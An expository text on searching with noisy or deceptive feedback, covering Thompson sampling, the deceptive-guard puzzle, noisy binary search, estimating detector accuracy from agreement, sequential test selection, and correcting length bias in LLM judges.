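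### A row of doors

Glimsdal and Granmo describe the problem as a puzzle. A prisoner faces a row of doors, one of which leads to freedom, with a guard between each pair of neighbouring doors. Once a day the prisoner may ask one guard whether that door is to the left or to the right. A fixed share of the guards always tell the truth and the rest always lie, but they swap places at random every morning, so the prisoner can't learn which guard to trust.

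Each answer is therefore true with the same unknown probability t, called the truthfulness, which is the same as the detector's accuracy. The discrimination J is 2t − 1. If t is below one half, the feedback is deceptive.

Each hypothesis pairs a door with a truthfulness. After an answer, the prisoner updates every pair by Bayes' rule. Given a door and a truthfulness t, the answer has probability

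- t if the answer points from the guard towards that door, or
- 1 − t if it points away from it.

Suppose there are three doors, the truthfulness is 0.8 or 0.2, and all six pairs of door and truthfulness are equally likely. On the first day, the guard between doors 1 and 2 says "right". On the second, the guard between doors 2 and 3 says "left".

| Door | Truthfulness | At the start | After "right" | After "left" |
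|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.121 |

After the first answer, each door still has a probability of 1/3, because the prisoner has no idea yet whether to believe it. The chance that the truthfulness is 0.8 rises to 0.6, because the answer pointed right and two of the three doors are on the right. The second answer raises the probability of door 2 to 0.515, since both answers point towards it. It also raises the chance that the truthfulness is 0.8 to 0.727.

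If the second guard had also said "right", doors 1 and 3 would each have a probability of 0.405, and the chance that the guards' truthfulness is 0.8 would be back at 0.5. The two answers would fit equally well with mostly truthful guards pointing towards door 3 or mostly lying guards pointing away from door 1.

### Consistent lies are informative

If every truthfulness from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and k of n answers point towards a door, the posterior probability of that door is proportional to 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose that, of ten answers, nine point towards door A, five towards door B and one towards door C. The numbers of ways are 10, 252 and 10, so A and C are each about 25 times as likely as B, even though nine of the ten answers point away from C.

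To decide between A and C, the prisoner needs answers from guards on both sides of a door. Guards on either side of the door to freedom usually point towards it if they mostly tell the truth, and away from it if they mostly lie.

This doesn't work for the doors at the ends of the row. If door 1 leads to freedom and the truthfulness is 0.8, every guard says "left" 80 per cent of the time. They would do the same if the last door led to freedom and the truthfulness were 0.2. Asking more questions can't distinguish these two cases, so a prisoner with a uniform prior ends up considering the first and last doors equally likely. One extra guard to the left of door 1 would solve the problem, because the true answer there is always "right".

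### Which guard to ask

The prisoner picks a door at random, according to the current door probabilities, and asks a guard next to it. If the door has a guard on each side, the prisoner picks one at random, with each guard's chance proportional to the combined probability of the two doors beside that guard.

Suppose the door probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the prisoner draws door 2, the doors beside the guard on its left have a combined probability of 0.3, and those beside the guard on its right 0.9, so the prisoner asks the guard on the right three times in four. Over all three possible draws, the prisoner asks the guard between doors 2 and 3 on 85 per cent of days. Drawing the detector's reliability as well would change nothing, as in the search of the boxes.

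### How many questions it takes

In the experiments, the doors become evenly spaced positions on a line from 0 to 1. Glimsdal and Granmo counted the questions needed to put 95 per cent of the probability within 0.01 of the target. With a truthfulness of 0.8 and about 100 positions, a searcher who knew the truthfulness needed 31 questions on average, and one who had to learn it needed about 51. Increasing the number of positions to 6,400 raised the average only to 41 when the truthfulness was known, and a finer grid for the truthfulness made no clear difference.

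They also tested priors that favoured the wrong values. The target was at 0.85 and the truthfulness was also 0.85. A correct prior was a bell curve centred on 0.85, and a wrong one was centred on 0.15. The table shows the average number of questions:

| Prior for the position | Correct prior for truthfulness | Flat prior | Wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 30 | 41 |
| Flat | 36 | 36 | 41 |
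| Wrong | 45 | 46 | 113 |

The search takes 5 to 10 more questions with one wrong prior than with two flat priors. With two wrong priors it takes 77 more, because together they favour the mirror image of the truth. If the target were at 0.15 and the truthfulness were 0.15, the searcher would hear "right" 85 per cent of the time at every point between 0.15 and 0.85, as in the real case, where both are 0.85. Only questions outside that range can correct the mistake.

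### When most answers are true

Glimsdal and Granmo then measured regret, which here is the distance between the point where the searcher asks and the target, added up over 1,000 questions and averaged over 10,000 trials. To see how much the random draws matter, they gave their joint posterior to three older rules that normally require a known error rate:

- probabilistic bisection,
- the Burnashev–Zigangirov algorithm, and
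- noisy generalized binary search.

All three ask at or near the posterior median, the point with half of the probability on either side. Their prior assumed that most answers are true, and Glimsdal and Granmo also ran Thompson sampling with that prior. The table shows the regret with the target at 0.85:

| Rule | Truthfulness 0.65 | Truthfulness 0.75 | Truthfulness 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, any truthfulness possible | 36.4 | 12.9 | 6.2 |
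| Thompson sampling, most answers assumed true | 22.5 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Probabilistic bisection | 32.7 | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| Burnashev–Zigangirov | 27.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Noisy generalized binary search | 48.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The last four rows share the same prior, so they differ only in where the searcher asks. Across three target positions and three levels of truthfulness, one of the median rules had the lowest regret in seven of the nine cases. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret in the other two, where truthfulness was 0.65 and the target was at 0.85 or 0.95.

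Random draws also made the regret vary less. With a truthfulness of 0.65 and the target at 0.85, the standard deviation of the regret was 14 for Thompson sampling with the shared prior and between 41 and 84 for the median rules.

The first two rows show that allowing for deception raises the regret, and raises it more when the target is near the end of the line, where there is little room to ask questions on its far side. At a truthfulness of 0.65, it raised the regret from 22 to 29 with the target at 0.25, and from 24 to 57 with the target at 0.95.

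These comparisons depend on small details. The three median rules are almost the same, with differences such as whether the searcher asks at a grid position or between two positions. But at a truthfulness of 0.85, probabilistic bisection had almost six times the regret of noisy generalized binary search.

### When most answers are false

With the target still at 0.85 and a truthfulness of 0.15, Glimsdal and Granmo report a regret of 6.2 for Thompson sampling, the same as at a truthfulness of 0.85. For the median rules, they report regrets of 77.5 for probabilistic bisection, 191.2 for noisy generalized binary search and 352.5 for Burnashev–Zigangirov. They say all the rules now used the prior that allows any truthfulness.

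The table with these results contains an error. For a truthfulness of 0.85, it lists regrets of 31.5, 1.4 and 4.9 for the median rules, which match the standard deviations from the earlier experiment. The averages from that experiment were 8.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The journal article repeats the incorrect figures from an earlier version, in which Glimsdal and Granmo (2018) describe them as averages.

The figures for a truthfulness of 0.15 might therefore be standard deviations too, but Thompson sampling would still do better. Regret in this experiment must lie between 0 and 850, so its standard deviation can be large only if its average is large enough. Standard deviations of 77.5, 191.2 and 352.5 would require averages of at least about 7, 45 and 188.

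The figure of 352.5 is probably a real average, because a searcher who asks 1,000 times at 0.4975, the point just left of the middle of the grid, loses exactly that much. A median rule can get stuck there. In the example with three doors, one answer left all the door probabilities at 1/3, and more answers from the same guard would never change them. Each answer shows only that the target is on one side if the guards are truthful and on the other if they lie. With a prior that treats t and 1 − t as equally likely, these two possibilities stay equally likely, so the median stays in the middle and the searcher keeps asking the same question. Glimsdal and Granmo don't explain how the other two rules got away from the middle.

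The joint posterior therefore makes it possible to recognise false answers, but the searcher also has to query several places. Random draws ensure this. A fixed rule that alternated between two points would also keep the search from getting stuck.

Symmetric hierarchical search, an earlier method, uses neither a joint posterior nor Thompson sampling. It runs two searches together, one that takes the answers as true and one that reverses them, and switches between them. Its regret was 6.5 at both levels of truthfulness, almost as low as Thompson sampling's. But it needs a truthfulness above about 0.62 or below about 0.38, and at 0.65 its regret was 152, compared with 36 for Thompson sampling. Another method first asks about 200 questions to find out whether the answers are deceptive. Its regret was 843 in the deceptive case.

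### Finding where a curve crosses zero

Feedback can be deceptive even when nobody is lying. Suppose an engineer wants to find the setting at which a noisy measurement changes sign, but doesn't know whether it changes from negative to positive or from positive to negative. The engineer can treat a positive measurement as meaning "the target is to the left". If that is backwards, most of the answers are false, and a searcher with a joint posterior can discover this during the search.

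Glimsdal and Granmo tested this on three curves, with 250 questions per trial. The median rules require the direction to be known, so they began with 62 questions at the ends of the line, which added about 31 to their regret. On a steadily changing curve with a truthfulness of 0.85, regret was 8.6 for Thompson sampling and 32.9 for noisy generalized binary search, but only 1.9 of the 32.9 came after the first 62 questions.

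The length of that phase largely decides the comparison. Glimsdal and Granmo say that 62 questions give 99 per cent certainty when the truthfulness is 0.55, but the inequality they use requires about 1,060. When the truthfulness is 0.85, nine questions are enough. They would add about 4.5, and noisy generalized binary search would then come out ahead of Thompson sampling. A searcher who doesn't know the truthfulness can't fix the number in advance, but could stop as soon as the answers clearly favour one direction.

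On the same curve, stochastic approximation, a classical method that takes smaller and smaller steps, had lower regret than Thompson sampling at every noise level. But it did very badly on the other two curves, which don't steadily rise or fall.

In these tests, answers were equally likely to be true at every point. With real measurements, noise matters more as the curve approaches zero, so answers near the target are little better than coin flips. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) therefore repeats the question at each point until the evidence for one direction passes a threshold. The searcher then updates the probabilities as if that direction were right with a fixed probability above one half. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of points tested, but each point takes more questions as the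 searcher gets closer to the target. Measured by the total number of questions T, the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T.

This method requires every point to give true answers more than half the time. If most answers are false, the tests strongly favor the wrong direction. Glimsdal and Granmo included the method in their comparison for mostly true answers, but their test of it probably contains a mistake. Its regret was 247 with the target at 0.25 and 785 with the target at 0.85, about what a searcher would lose by staying near the left end of the line. With the target at 0.85, the regret also rose as more of the answers were true.

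*Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (Rodriguez and Ludkovski, 2017) compares random and fixed rules for choosing the next point to ask about when the chance of a true answer varies from point to point and has to be estimated. In each round, the searcher asks the same question hundreds of times, uses the majority's share of the answers as the estimate, and then updates the probability distribution for the target's location. One rule draws the next point at random from this distribution, as Thompson sampling does. Another alternates between the distribution's 25th and 75th percentiles.

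With 20,000 questions in batches of 500, both rules ended about 0.0024 from the target on average. The random rule learned faster at first, but the fixed rule improved more later. The 95 per cent intervals contained the target in only 30 per cent of runs for the random rule and 20 per cent for the fixed one.

The intervals were too narrow because the searcher used a plug-in estimate of the truthfulness, which is too high near the target. The majority's share can never be below one half, so ten coin-flip answers look 62 per cent truthful on average. Larger batches reduce the error, but the searcher can then ask at fewer points. Rodriguez and Ludkovski left open the problem of finding a method of this kind that is sure to settle on the right point.

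### What is proved

Glimsdal and Granmo call their findings "purely empirical" and leave a proof of convergence to later work. A proof could not cover the first and last doors. For the others, it would have to show that the random draws produce enough questions on both sides of the target.

Guarantees do exist for noisy binary search, in which the searcher asks whether a target lies above or below a chosen position and some answers are wrong. If the error rate p is known, each answer provides at most

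1 − H(p) = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. Finding one position among n takes log₂ n bits. For 1,000 positions, that means about 10 questions without errors, 26 with an error rate of 0.15, 53 with 0.25 and 151 with 0.35. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, proved that a searcher can match these numbers up to smaller terms, with any chosen probability of success. They also found a gap in an influential earlier proof, which treated the answers from one part of the line as independent even though earlier answers had determined where the searcher asked.

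The searcher must also check the result, and *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) shows that this requires some questions comparing the target with its immediate neighbours. With an error rate of 0.2 and a 1 per cent chance of a wrong result, this check takes about 11 questions on top of the 36 for finding the position.

Simpler methods need more questions. One, analysed in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), repeats each question of an ordinary binary search and takes the majority answer. With the same error rates and 1,024 positions, each of the ten questions needs about 21 repetitions, or 210 in total. In *Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions*, Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues (2025) let the two halves of each split overlap, so a mistake near the boundary is less likely to rule out the target. A larger overlap makes the search safer but longer.

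Fewer guarantees cover unknown error rates. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) keeps a joint posterior over the target and the error rates of several people or sensors, and chooses the questions that most reduce uncertainty instead of drawing at random. It assumes every error rate is below one half, and its bound on the search error applies to known rates. For a single source with an error rate of 0.2, the bound guarantees a result within 0.01 of the target with 99 per cent probability after 92 questions.

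Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, allow the error rate to be unknown and to differ from place to place. They assume only that the chance of a given answer never falls as the searcher moves along the line, and they look for the point where that chance crosses a chosen level, to within a chosen margin. Their method can be set to succeed with any chosen probability, and it needs close to the theoretical minimum number of questions. In simulations with a billion positions, a search that repeated each question needed 2.3 times as many questions as their method.

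This result extends to deceptive feedback. If the guards are mostly truthful, the share of "left" answers rises from 1 − t to t as the prisoner passes the door to freedom. If they mostly lie, it falls from 1 − t to t. By first comparing the answers at the two ends, the prisoner can tell whether the guards mostly lie and, if so, reverse all the answers. The comparison fails only if the door to freedom is at one of the ends.

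In communication theory, *Achieving the Empirical Capacity Using Feedback Part I* (Shayevitz and Feder, 2008) gives a scheme for sending bits over a channel that reverses an unknown share p of them, when the sender sees what arrives. The paper proves that the scheme approaches a rate of 1 − H(p) bits per transmission, the rate possible if the sender had known p in advance. This holds for any p, so a channel that reverses 85 per cent of the bits carries as much as one that reverses 15 per cent. A target on a line corresponds to the message and each answer to a transmitted bit, but the sender has more freedom than the guards. For instance, the sender can transmit a bit that the receiver already expects, which is like asking the extra guard to the left of door 1.

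Most of these guarantees, like the model of Glimsdal and Granmo, treat errors as independent from one answer to the next. Real errors can have a shared cause, as with the silent beacons of Flight 447, so asking again can add less information than the formulas assume. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) proves a guarantee for a search in which earlier errors may help predict later ones. The searcher checks each step with a chain of repeated questions and goes back when a check fails. The chains get longer further into the search.

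## How can it choose among detectors when the truth is never shown?

Thompson sampling can choose among detectors without ever seeing the truth, but only if their errors follow a pattern that can't be confirmed from the reports. If three detectors make independent errors, for example, the user can work out each one's accuracy from how often they agree. If the detectors run in order of cost, a version of Thompson sampling can learn where to stop, provided that a condition called weak dominance holds. If the errors don't follow the assumed pattern, more reports can make the user more confident in the wrong detector.

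### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose a rescue team has three cameras, A, B and C, which photograph the same areas and report "person" or "nothing". Nobody ever checks the areas. Each camera is equally likely to err whether or not a person is there. A and B agree on 74 per cent of the areas, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent.

Two cameras agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, the chance of this is

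a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) = (1 + J_A × J_B) / 2,

because the discrimination J of each camera is twice its accuracy minus 1. Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of two discriminations:

- J_A × J_B = 0.48
- J_A × J_C = 0.32
- J_B × J_C = 0.24

Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 cancels J_B and J_C and leaves J_A² = 0.64. J_A is therefore 0.8, so A's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

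Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, study this method for workers who label images or texts for small payments when nobody knows the correct labels. They point out that the calculation has a second solution, because −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Cameras with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree exactly as often as cameras with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Bonald and Combes rule out the second solution by assuming that the average discrimination is positive.

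Two cameras are not enough to work out how accurate each one is. If A and B agree 74 per cent of the time, that shows only that the product of their discriminations is 0.48. One camera could be perfect and the other 74 per cent accurate, or both could be about 85 per cent accurate. Adding a third camera that guesses at random doesn't help, because the product of its discrimination and either of the others' is zero.

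The method also needs a lot of data. With only 100 areas, the agreement rate between B and C has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. An error of that size in this rate alone would move the estimate of A's accuracy to 84 per cent or to an impossible 102 per cent, depending on its direction. Bonald and Combes prove that the number of cases needed for a given precision grows steeply as the detectors get worse. Their guarantee requires about sixteen times as many cases if every detector's discrimination is halved.

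### Shared mistakes

The calculation fails if the detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose B and C use similar software, and the same warm rocks fool both. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they are wrong together in 12 per cent of areas, instead of the 6 per cent that independence implies. B and C then agree on 74 per cent of areas instead of 62 per cent, and the estimates change:

| Camera | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
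|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 78 per cent |
| B | 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 92 per cent |
| C | 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 78 per cent |

The team would now choose B. More flights wouldn't reveal the mistake, because independent cameras with accuracies of 78, 92 and 78 per cent would agree with each other exactly as often as these cameras do.

Bonald and Combes tested their algorithm, which estimates each worker's accuracy from the most informative pair of other workers, on six public datasets with known answers. The table compares its errors with those of a simple majority vote:

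| Dataset | Labels per worker | Errors, majority vote (per cent) | Errors, agreement method (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 108 | 24 | 18 |
| Web | 88 | 14 | 3 |
| Dog | 74 | 18 | 20 |
| Temp | 61 | 6 | 8 |
| RTE | 49 | 10 | 38 |
| Duchenne | 19 | 28 | 26 |

The method clearly beat majority voting only on Bird and Web, where each worker had labelled the most items. On RTE, one older method got 89 per cent of the answers wrong, while majority voting got 10 per cent wrong. This suggests that the older method had swapped the two possible answers.

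Shared errors are common among language models that act as judges of other models' output. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

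9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by accuracy, and a classic method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and the independent estimate on any of four datasets, even using the correct answers.

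A judge can also make the same errors as the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Weaker models got higher marks than they deserved, because the judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake.

A more cautious approach drops the assumption of independence and works out which accuracies are consistent with the reports. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) does this for language models used as judges, allowing for errors they share. With the original agreement rates, the three cameras' reports conflict in 49 per cent of areas. At least one camera must be wrong in each of those areas, so the three error rates add up to at least 0.49. The team can then be sure that at least one camera is less than 85 per cent accurate, but it can't tell which.

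### Tests in order of cost

Hospitals and airports often use detectors in sequence, with cheap tests first and expensive ones later. After each test, the user decides whether to act on its result or pay for the next one. In *Sequential Learning without Feedback*, Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama (2016) asked whether the user can learn the best place to stop without ever being told the correct answer. This is a case of partial monitoring, in which the decision-maker's observations may not reveal the loss.

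The best test has the lowest sum of error rate and cost, with both in the same units. Verma, Hanawal and colleagues (2019), in *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection*, give the example of three sets of heart measurements that cost $32, $397 and $601 and have error rates of about 29, 20 and 15 per cent. If a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as losing $1,000, the totals are 0.32, 0.60 and 0.75, so the cheapest set is best. If it does as much harm as losing $10,000, they are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.21, so the most expensive set is best.

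The user doesn't know the error rates, but can see how often two tests disagree. Suppose a clinic has a quick test that is wrong for 30 per cent of patients and a laboratory test that is wrong for 20 per cent. For yes-or-no tests, every disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong. Say that the laboratory test is right and the quick test wrong for 15 per cent of patients, and the reverse is true for 5 per cent. The tests then disagree on 20 per cent of patients, and the laboratory test prevents errors for 15 − 5 = 10 per cent. In general, for any two tests i and j,

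error rate of i − error rate of j = (chance that i and j disagree) − 2 × (chance that i is right and j is wrong).

The clinic can measure the disagreement rate but not the last term, so it knows only that the laboratory test prevents errors for at most 20 per cent of patients.

If a later test is always right when an earlier one is, the last term is zero and the disagreement rate equals the reduction in errors. Hanawal and colleagues call this strong dominance. They checked it on two medical datasets with known diagnoses by comparing predictions from a few cheap measurements with predictions from all of them. For diabetes, the full set lowered the error rate from 32 to 23 per cent, but for 6.5 per cent of patients the full set was wrong and the cheap set was right. Hanawal and colleagues consider that share small enough to support their assumption. But by the identity above, the two sets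 disagree on 22 per cent of patients, more than twice the 9-point reduction in errors.

### Weak dominance

A simple rule is to treat the disagreement rate as if it were the reduction in errors, and pay for the laboratory test if it costs less than that. How well this works depends on the extra cost of the laboratory test:

| Extra cost | Best choice | Choice under the rule | Loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
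| 0.05 | Laboratory test | Laboratory test | 0 |
| 0.15 | Quick test | Laboratory test | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | Quick test | Quick test | 0 |

The rule fails when the extra cost lies between the true reduction in errors, 0.10, and the disagreement rate, 0.20. The weak dominance condition rules out such cases by requiring that the extra cost of going from the best test to any later one exceed the rate at which the two disagree. The condition holds automatically if the last test is the best, because no later test exists.

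With more than two tests, the rule is to stop at the earliest test for which every later test's additional cost exceeds the rate at which the two disagree. If no test meets this condition, the user continues to the last one. Under weak dominance, this rule finds the best test. The best test meets the condition by definition. Every earlier test fails it, because switching to the best test reduces the error rate by at least the additional cost, and the disagreement rate is at least as large as that reduction.

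The inequality in this condition must be strict. Hanawal and colleagues originally allowed the extra cost to equal the disagreement rate, but Verma and colleagues showed in 2019 that learning is then impossible. If the extra cost is exactly 0.25, no finite amount of data can distinguish a disagreement rate of 0.25 from one that is very slightly higher, yet the best test may differ between the two cases. They also showed that the tests needn't be in order of accuracy, as long as weak dominance holds.

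### Sampling the disagreement rates

Verma, Hanawal and Hemachandra (2020), in *Thompson Sampling for Unsupervised Sequential Selection*, turned this rule into an algorithm called USS-TS. The costs are known. For every pair of tests, the algorithm keeps a Beta distribution for the disagreement rate, starting from the uniform prior. For each patient, the clinic

1. runs the cheapest test,
2. draws a disagreement rate between this test and each later one from the corresponding Beta distributions,
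3. stops if every draw is smaller than the extra cost of the later test, and otherwise runs the next test and repeats step 2 from there, stopping in any case at the last test,
4. acts on the result of the last test it ran, and
5. compares the results of all the tests it ran, adding 1 to α for each pair that disagreed and 1 to β for each pair that agreed.

The algorithm draws disagreement rates and not error rates, because the reports contain no direct evidence about errors.

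Suppose the laboratory test costs an extra 0.25, and the clinic has run both tests on 50 patients and seen 10 disagreements. The posterior for the disagreement rate is Beta(11, 41). A draw from it exceeds 0.25 about 24 per cent of the time, and those are the patients who get the laboratory test. After 500 patients with 100 disagreements, the chance of using the laboratory test falls to about half a per cent. The clinic learns about both tests when it goes on to the laboratory test, but learns nothing about the laboratory test when it stops at the quick one.

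### Two sets of costs

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with three detectors and five sets of costs. The costs in the table include those of the earlier detectors in the sequence:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.394 | 0.290 | 0.136 |
| Cost in instance 1 | 0.05 | 0.285 | 0.45 |
| Total in instance 1 | 0.444 | 0.575 | 0.586 |
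| Cost in instance 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Total in instance 5 | 0.494 | 0.490 | 0.546 |

In instance 1, detector 1 is the best. Going on to detector 2 prevents errors in 10.4 per cent of cases at an extra cost of 0.235, and going on to detector 3 prevents them in 25.8 per cent at an extra cost of 0.40. Weak dominance holds, so detector 1 disagrees with detector 2 in less than 23.5 per cent of cases and with detector 3 in less than 40 per cent. The algorithm therefore settles on detector 1.

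In instance 5, detector 2 is the best by a small margin, but the algorithm misses it. Detector 1 rightly fails the test, since detector 2 costs only 0.10 more and disagrees with it in at least 10.4 per cent of cases. Detector 2 also fails, because detector 3 costs 0.21 more and disagrees with it in at least 21 per cent of cases, even though detector 3 prevents errors in only 15.4 per cent. The algorithm settles on detector 3 and loses 0.056 per case, or about 560 over 10,000 cases. The regret grows in proportion to the number of cases, so more data doesn't help.

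If detector 3's extra cost were below 0.154, it would be the best choice and the algorithm would be right. If it were expensive enough, the algorithm would reject it. Verma and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the costs. Regret rose with the extra cost while weak dominance failed, then dropped once the condition held again.

### How fast it learns

Under weak dominance, the expected number of times that USS-TS stops too early is bounded, however long it runs. Most of its regret comes from going too far. Over T cases, it chooses a given detector later than the best one about

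ln T / D(disagreement rate, extra cost)

times at most, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the Lai–Robbins limit. In the clinic, where the tests disagree on 20 per cent of patients, an extra cost of 0.25 gives about 2,000 unnecessary laboratory tests among a million patients. Each one loses 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, so the total loss is about 300. With an extra cost of 0.21, the decision is much closer. The formula then gives about 45,000 unnecessary tests, each losing 0.11, for a total of about 5,000.

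Close decisions add less regret under strong dominance. The laboratory test would then prevent errors for the full 20 per cent of patients, so each unnecessary test would add only 0.01 to the regret, and the total would be about 450. Verma and colleagues proved that worst-case regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, grows at most as T^(1/2) under strong dominance and as T^(2/3) under weak dominance. For a million cases, these are 1,000 and 10,000, before constants. Results on partial monitoring imply that no algorithm can improve on these powers of T.

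The proofs also assume that the draws rank the detectors consistently, so that if detector 1 beats detector 2 and detector 2 beats detector 3, detector 1 also beats detector 3. The algorithm draws each pair's disagreement rate separately and does not guarantee this consistency.

Verma and colleagues then used the diabetes and heart disease data, which have 768 and 297 patient records. For each disease they trained three classifiers, each using more measurements than the one before. For diabetes, the first used the patient's profile, the second added a glucose test, and the third added an insulin test. The error rates were 31, 23.3 and 22.8 per cent for diabetes, and 29, 20 and 15 per cent for heart disease. Each run had 10,000 rounds, so every record came up many times.

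For each disease, weak dominance held with four of the five sets of costs, and the average regret over 500 runs grew more and more slowly. USS-TS also had much lower regret than both the algorithm from the 2019 paper, which uses upper confidence bounds on the disagreement rates, and an earlier one by Hanawal and colleagues. With the fifth set of costs, weak dominance failed and regret grew linearly. Based on the listed costs and error rates, the algorithm used one test too many for both diseases and lost about 0.02 per patient.

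### Can the user check the condition?

Verma and colleagues could check weak dominance because they knew the correct diagnoses. A clinic that never learns the diagnoses can't check it. Hanawal and colleagues explain that a user who runs every test on enough patients learns how often each combination of results occurs, but not which diagnosis is right when the results conflict.

Suppose the tests disagree on 20 per cent of patients and the laboratory test costs an extra 0.15. If the laboratory test is right in every disagreement, it prevents errors for 20 per cent of patients and is worth its cost, so weak dominance holds because the last test is the best. If it is right in only three quarters of the disagreements, it prevents errors for a net 10 per cent of patients, so the quick test is better and weak dominance fails. The clinic sees the same results in both cases, so any rule that chooses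 correctly in one chooses wrongly in the other. Hanawal and colleagues proved more generally that a learner that succeeds whenever weak dominance holds can't also succeed in cases where it fails.

Even without knowing the true diagnoses, the clinic can be sure that stopping is better than going on if every later test's extra cost exceeds its disagreement rate. In the long run, USS-TS can therefore err only by going too far, as it did in instance 5. The clinic can rely on its advice to go on only if weak dominance holds.

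In the doubtful cases, a cautious clinic might instead always stop at the quick test. If it assumes only that the laboratory test is at least as accurate as the quick one, this choice loses at most 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 per patient. Always using the laboratory test, as USS-TS eventually would, could lose as much as 0.15.

Estimating accuracy from agreement would avoid the need for weak dominance, but it requires independent errors. The medical classifiers use overlapping measurements, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. Under strong dominance, a later test is wrong only for patients whom every earlier test also got wrong. If three such tests were right for 70, 80 and 90 per cent of patients, the agreement formula would give accuracies of 89, 102 and 89 per cent.

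### Correcting a biased judge

The same limit applies to language-model judges, even when the user knows their bias fairly well. Developers often ask a judge which of two answers is better, and many judges prefer longer or more elaborate answers. In tests reported in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time.

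The natural remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. In the standard model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer a to answer b are

θ_a − θ_b + c × (x_a − x_b) + κ,

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration and κ is its bias towards the answer shown first. Showing each pair in both orders identifies κ. But adding 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting 1 from c leaves every prediction unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't distinguish a judge that overrates elaborate answers from a set of answers in which the elaborate ones really are better.

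Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of judgments. When they changed c and refitted the qualities, the model fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

The usual software still reports an estimate of c because it starts from a prior. Under that prior, quality is unrelated to elaboration, so the software attributes almost all of the apparent advantage of elaborate answers to bias. The "corrected" scores therefore reflect the user's initial assumption.

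The assumption was true in one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, where they wrote the answers themselves and added elaboration regardless of quality. The aim was to find the five best of 30 answers. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the correction raised the share found from 50 to 82 per cent, and four other cheap judges improved by 20 to 27 points. Most of the stronger judges found all five without it. But on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, people tended to rate the longer ones higher, and the correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52 to 43 per cent.

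Choosing the comparisons carefully doesn't solve this problem. With 120 comparisons and no correction, Xu and colleagues found about half of the best answers using Llama, whether they worked through the pairs in turn or concentrated on answers near the cut-off. With the correction, in the experiment where its assumption was true, concentrating on those answers raised the share from 61 to 82 per cent, while Thompson sampling found 72 per cent. When the judge could give a new verdict each time it saw the same pair, Thompson sampling no longer differed significantly from concentrating on answers near the cut-off.

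The user can identify c by showing the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same answer. Both have the same quality θ, so it cancels, and the judge's preference reveals its bias. As with the volunteer standing under the trees in the search for the hiker, the user creates a case whose truth is known. The method assumes that the elaboration adds nothing of value. Comparing two versions of each of 40 answers gave strong evidence about c, while the same number of unpaired answers gave none.

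The alternative is to buy some correct answers. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that uses the correction only if the corrected scores agree with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With five trusted comparisons, the rule wrongly applied the correction twice in 6,000 decisions, and with ten or more it never did. It also often rejected corrections that would have helped, accepting them 22 per cent of the time with five trusted comparisons and 59 per cent with 40. Buying those 40 from a strong judge cost about ten times as much as all the cheap judge's comparisons.

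## Will Thompson sampling pay to check its detector?

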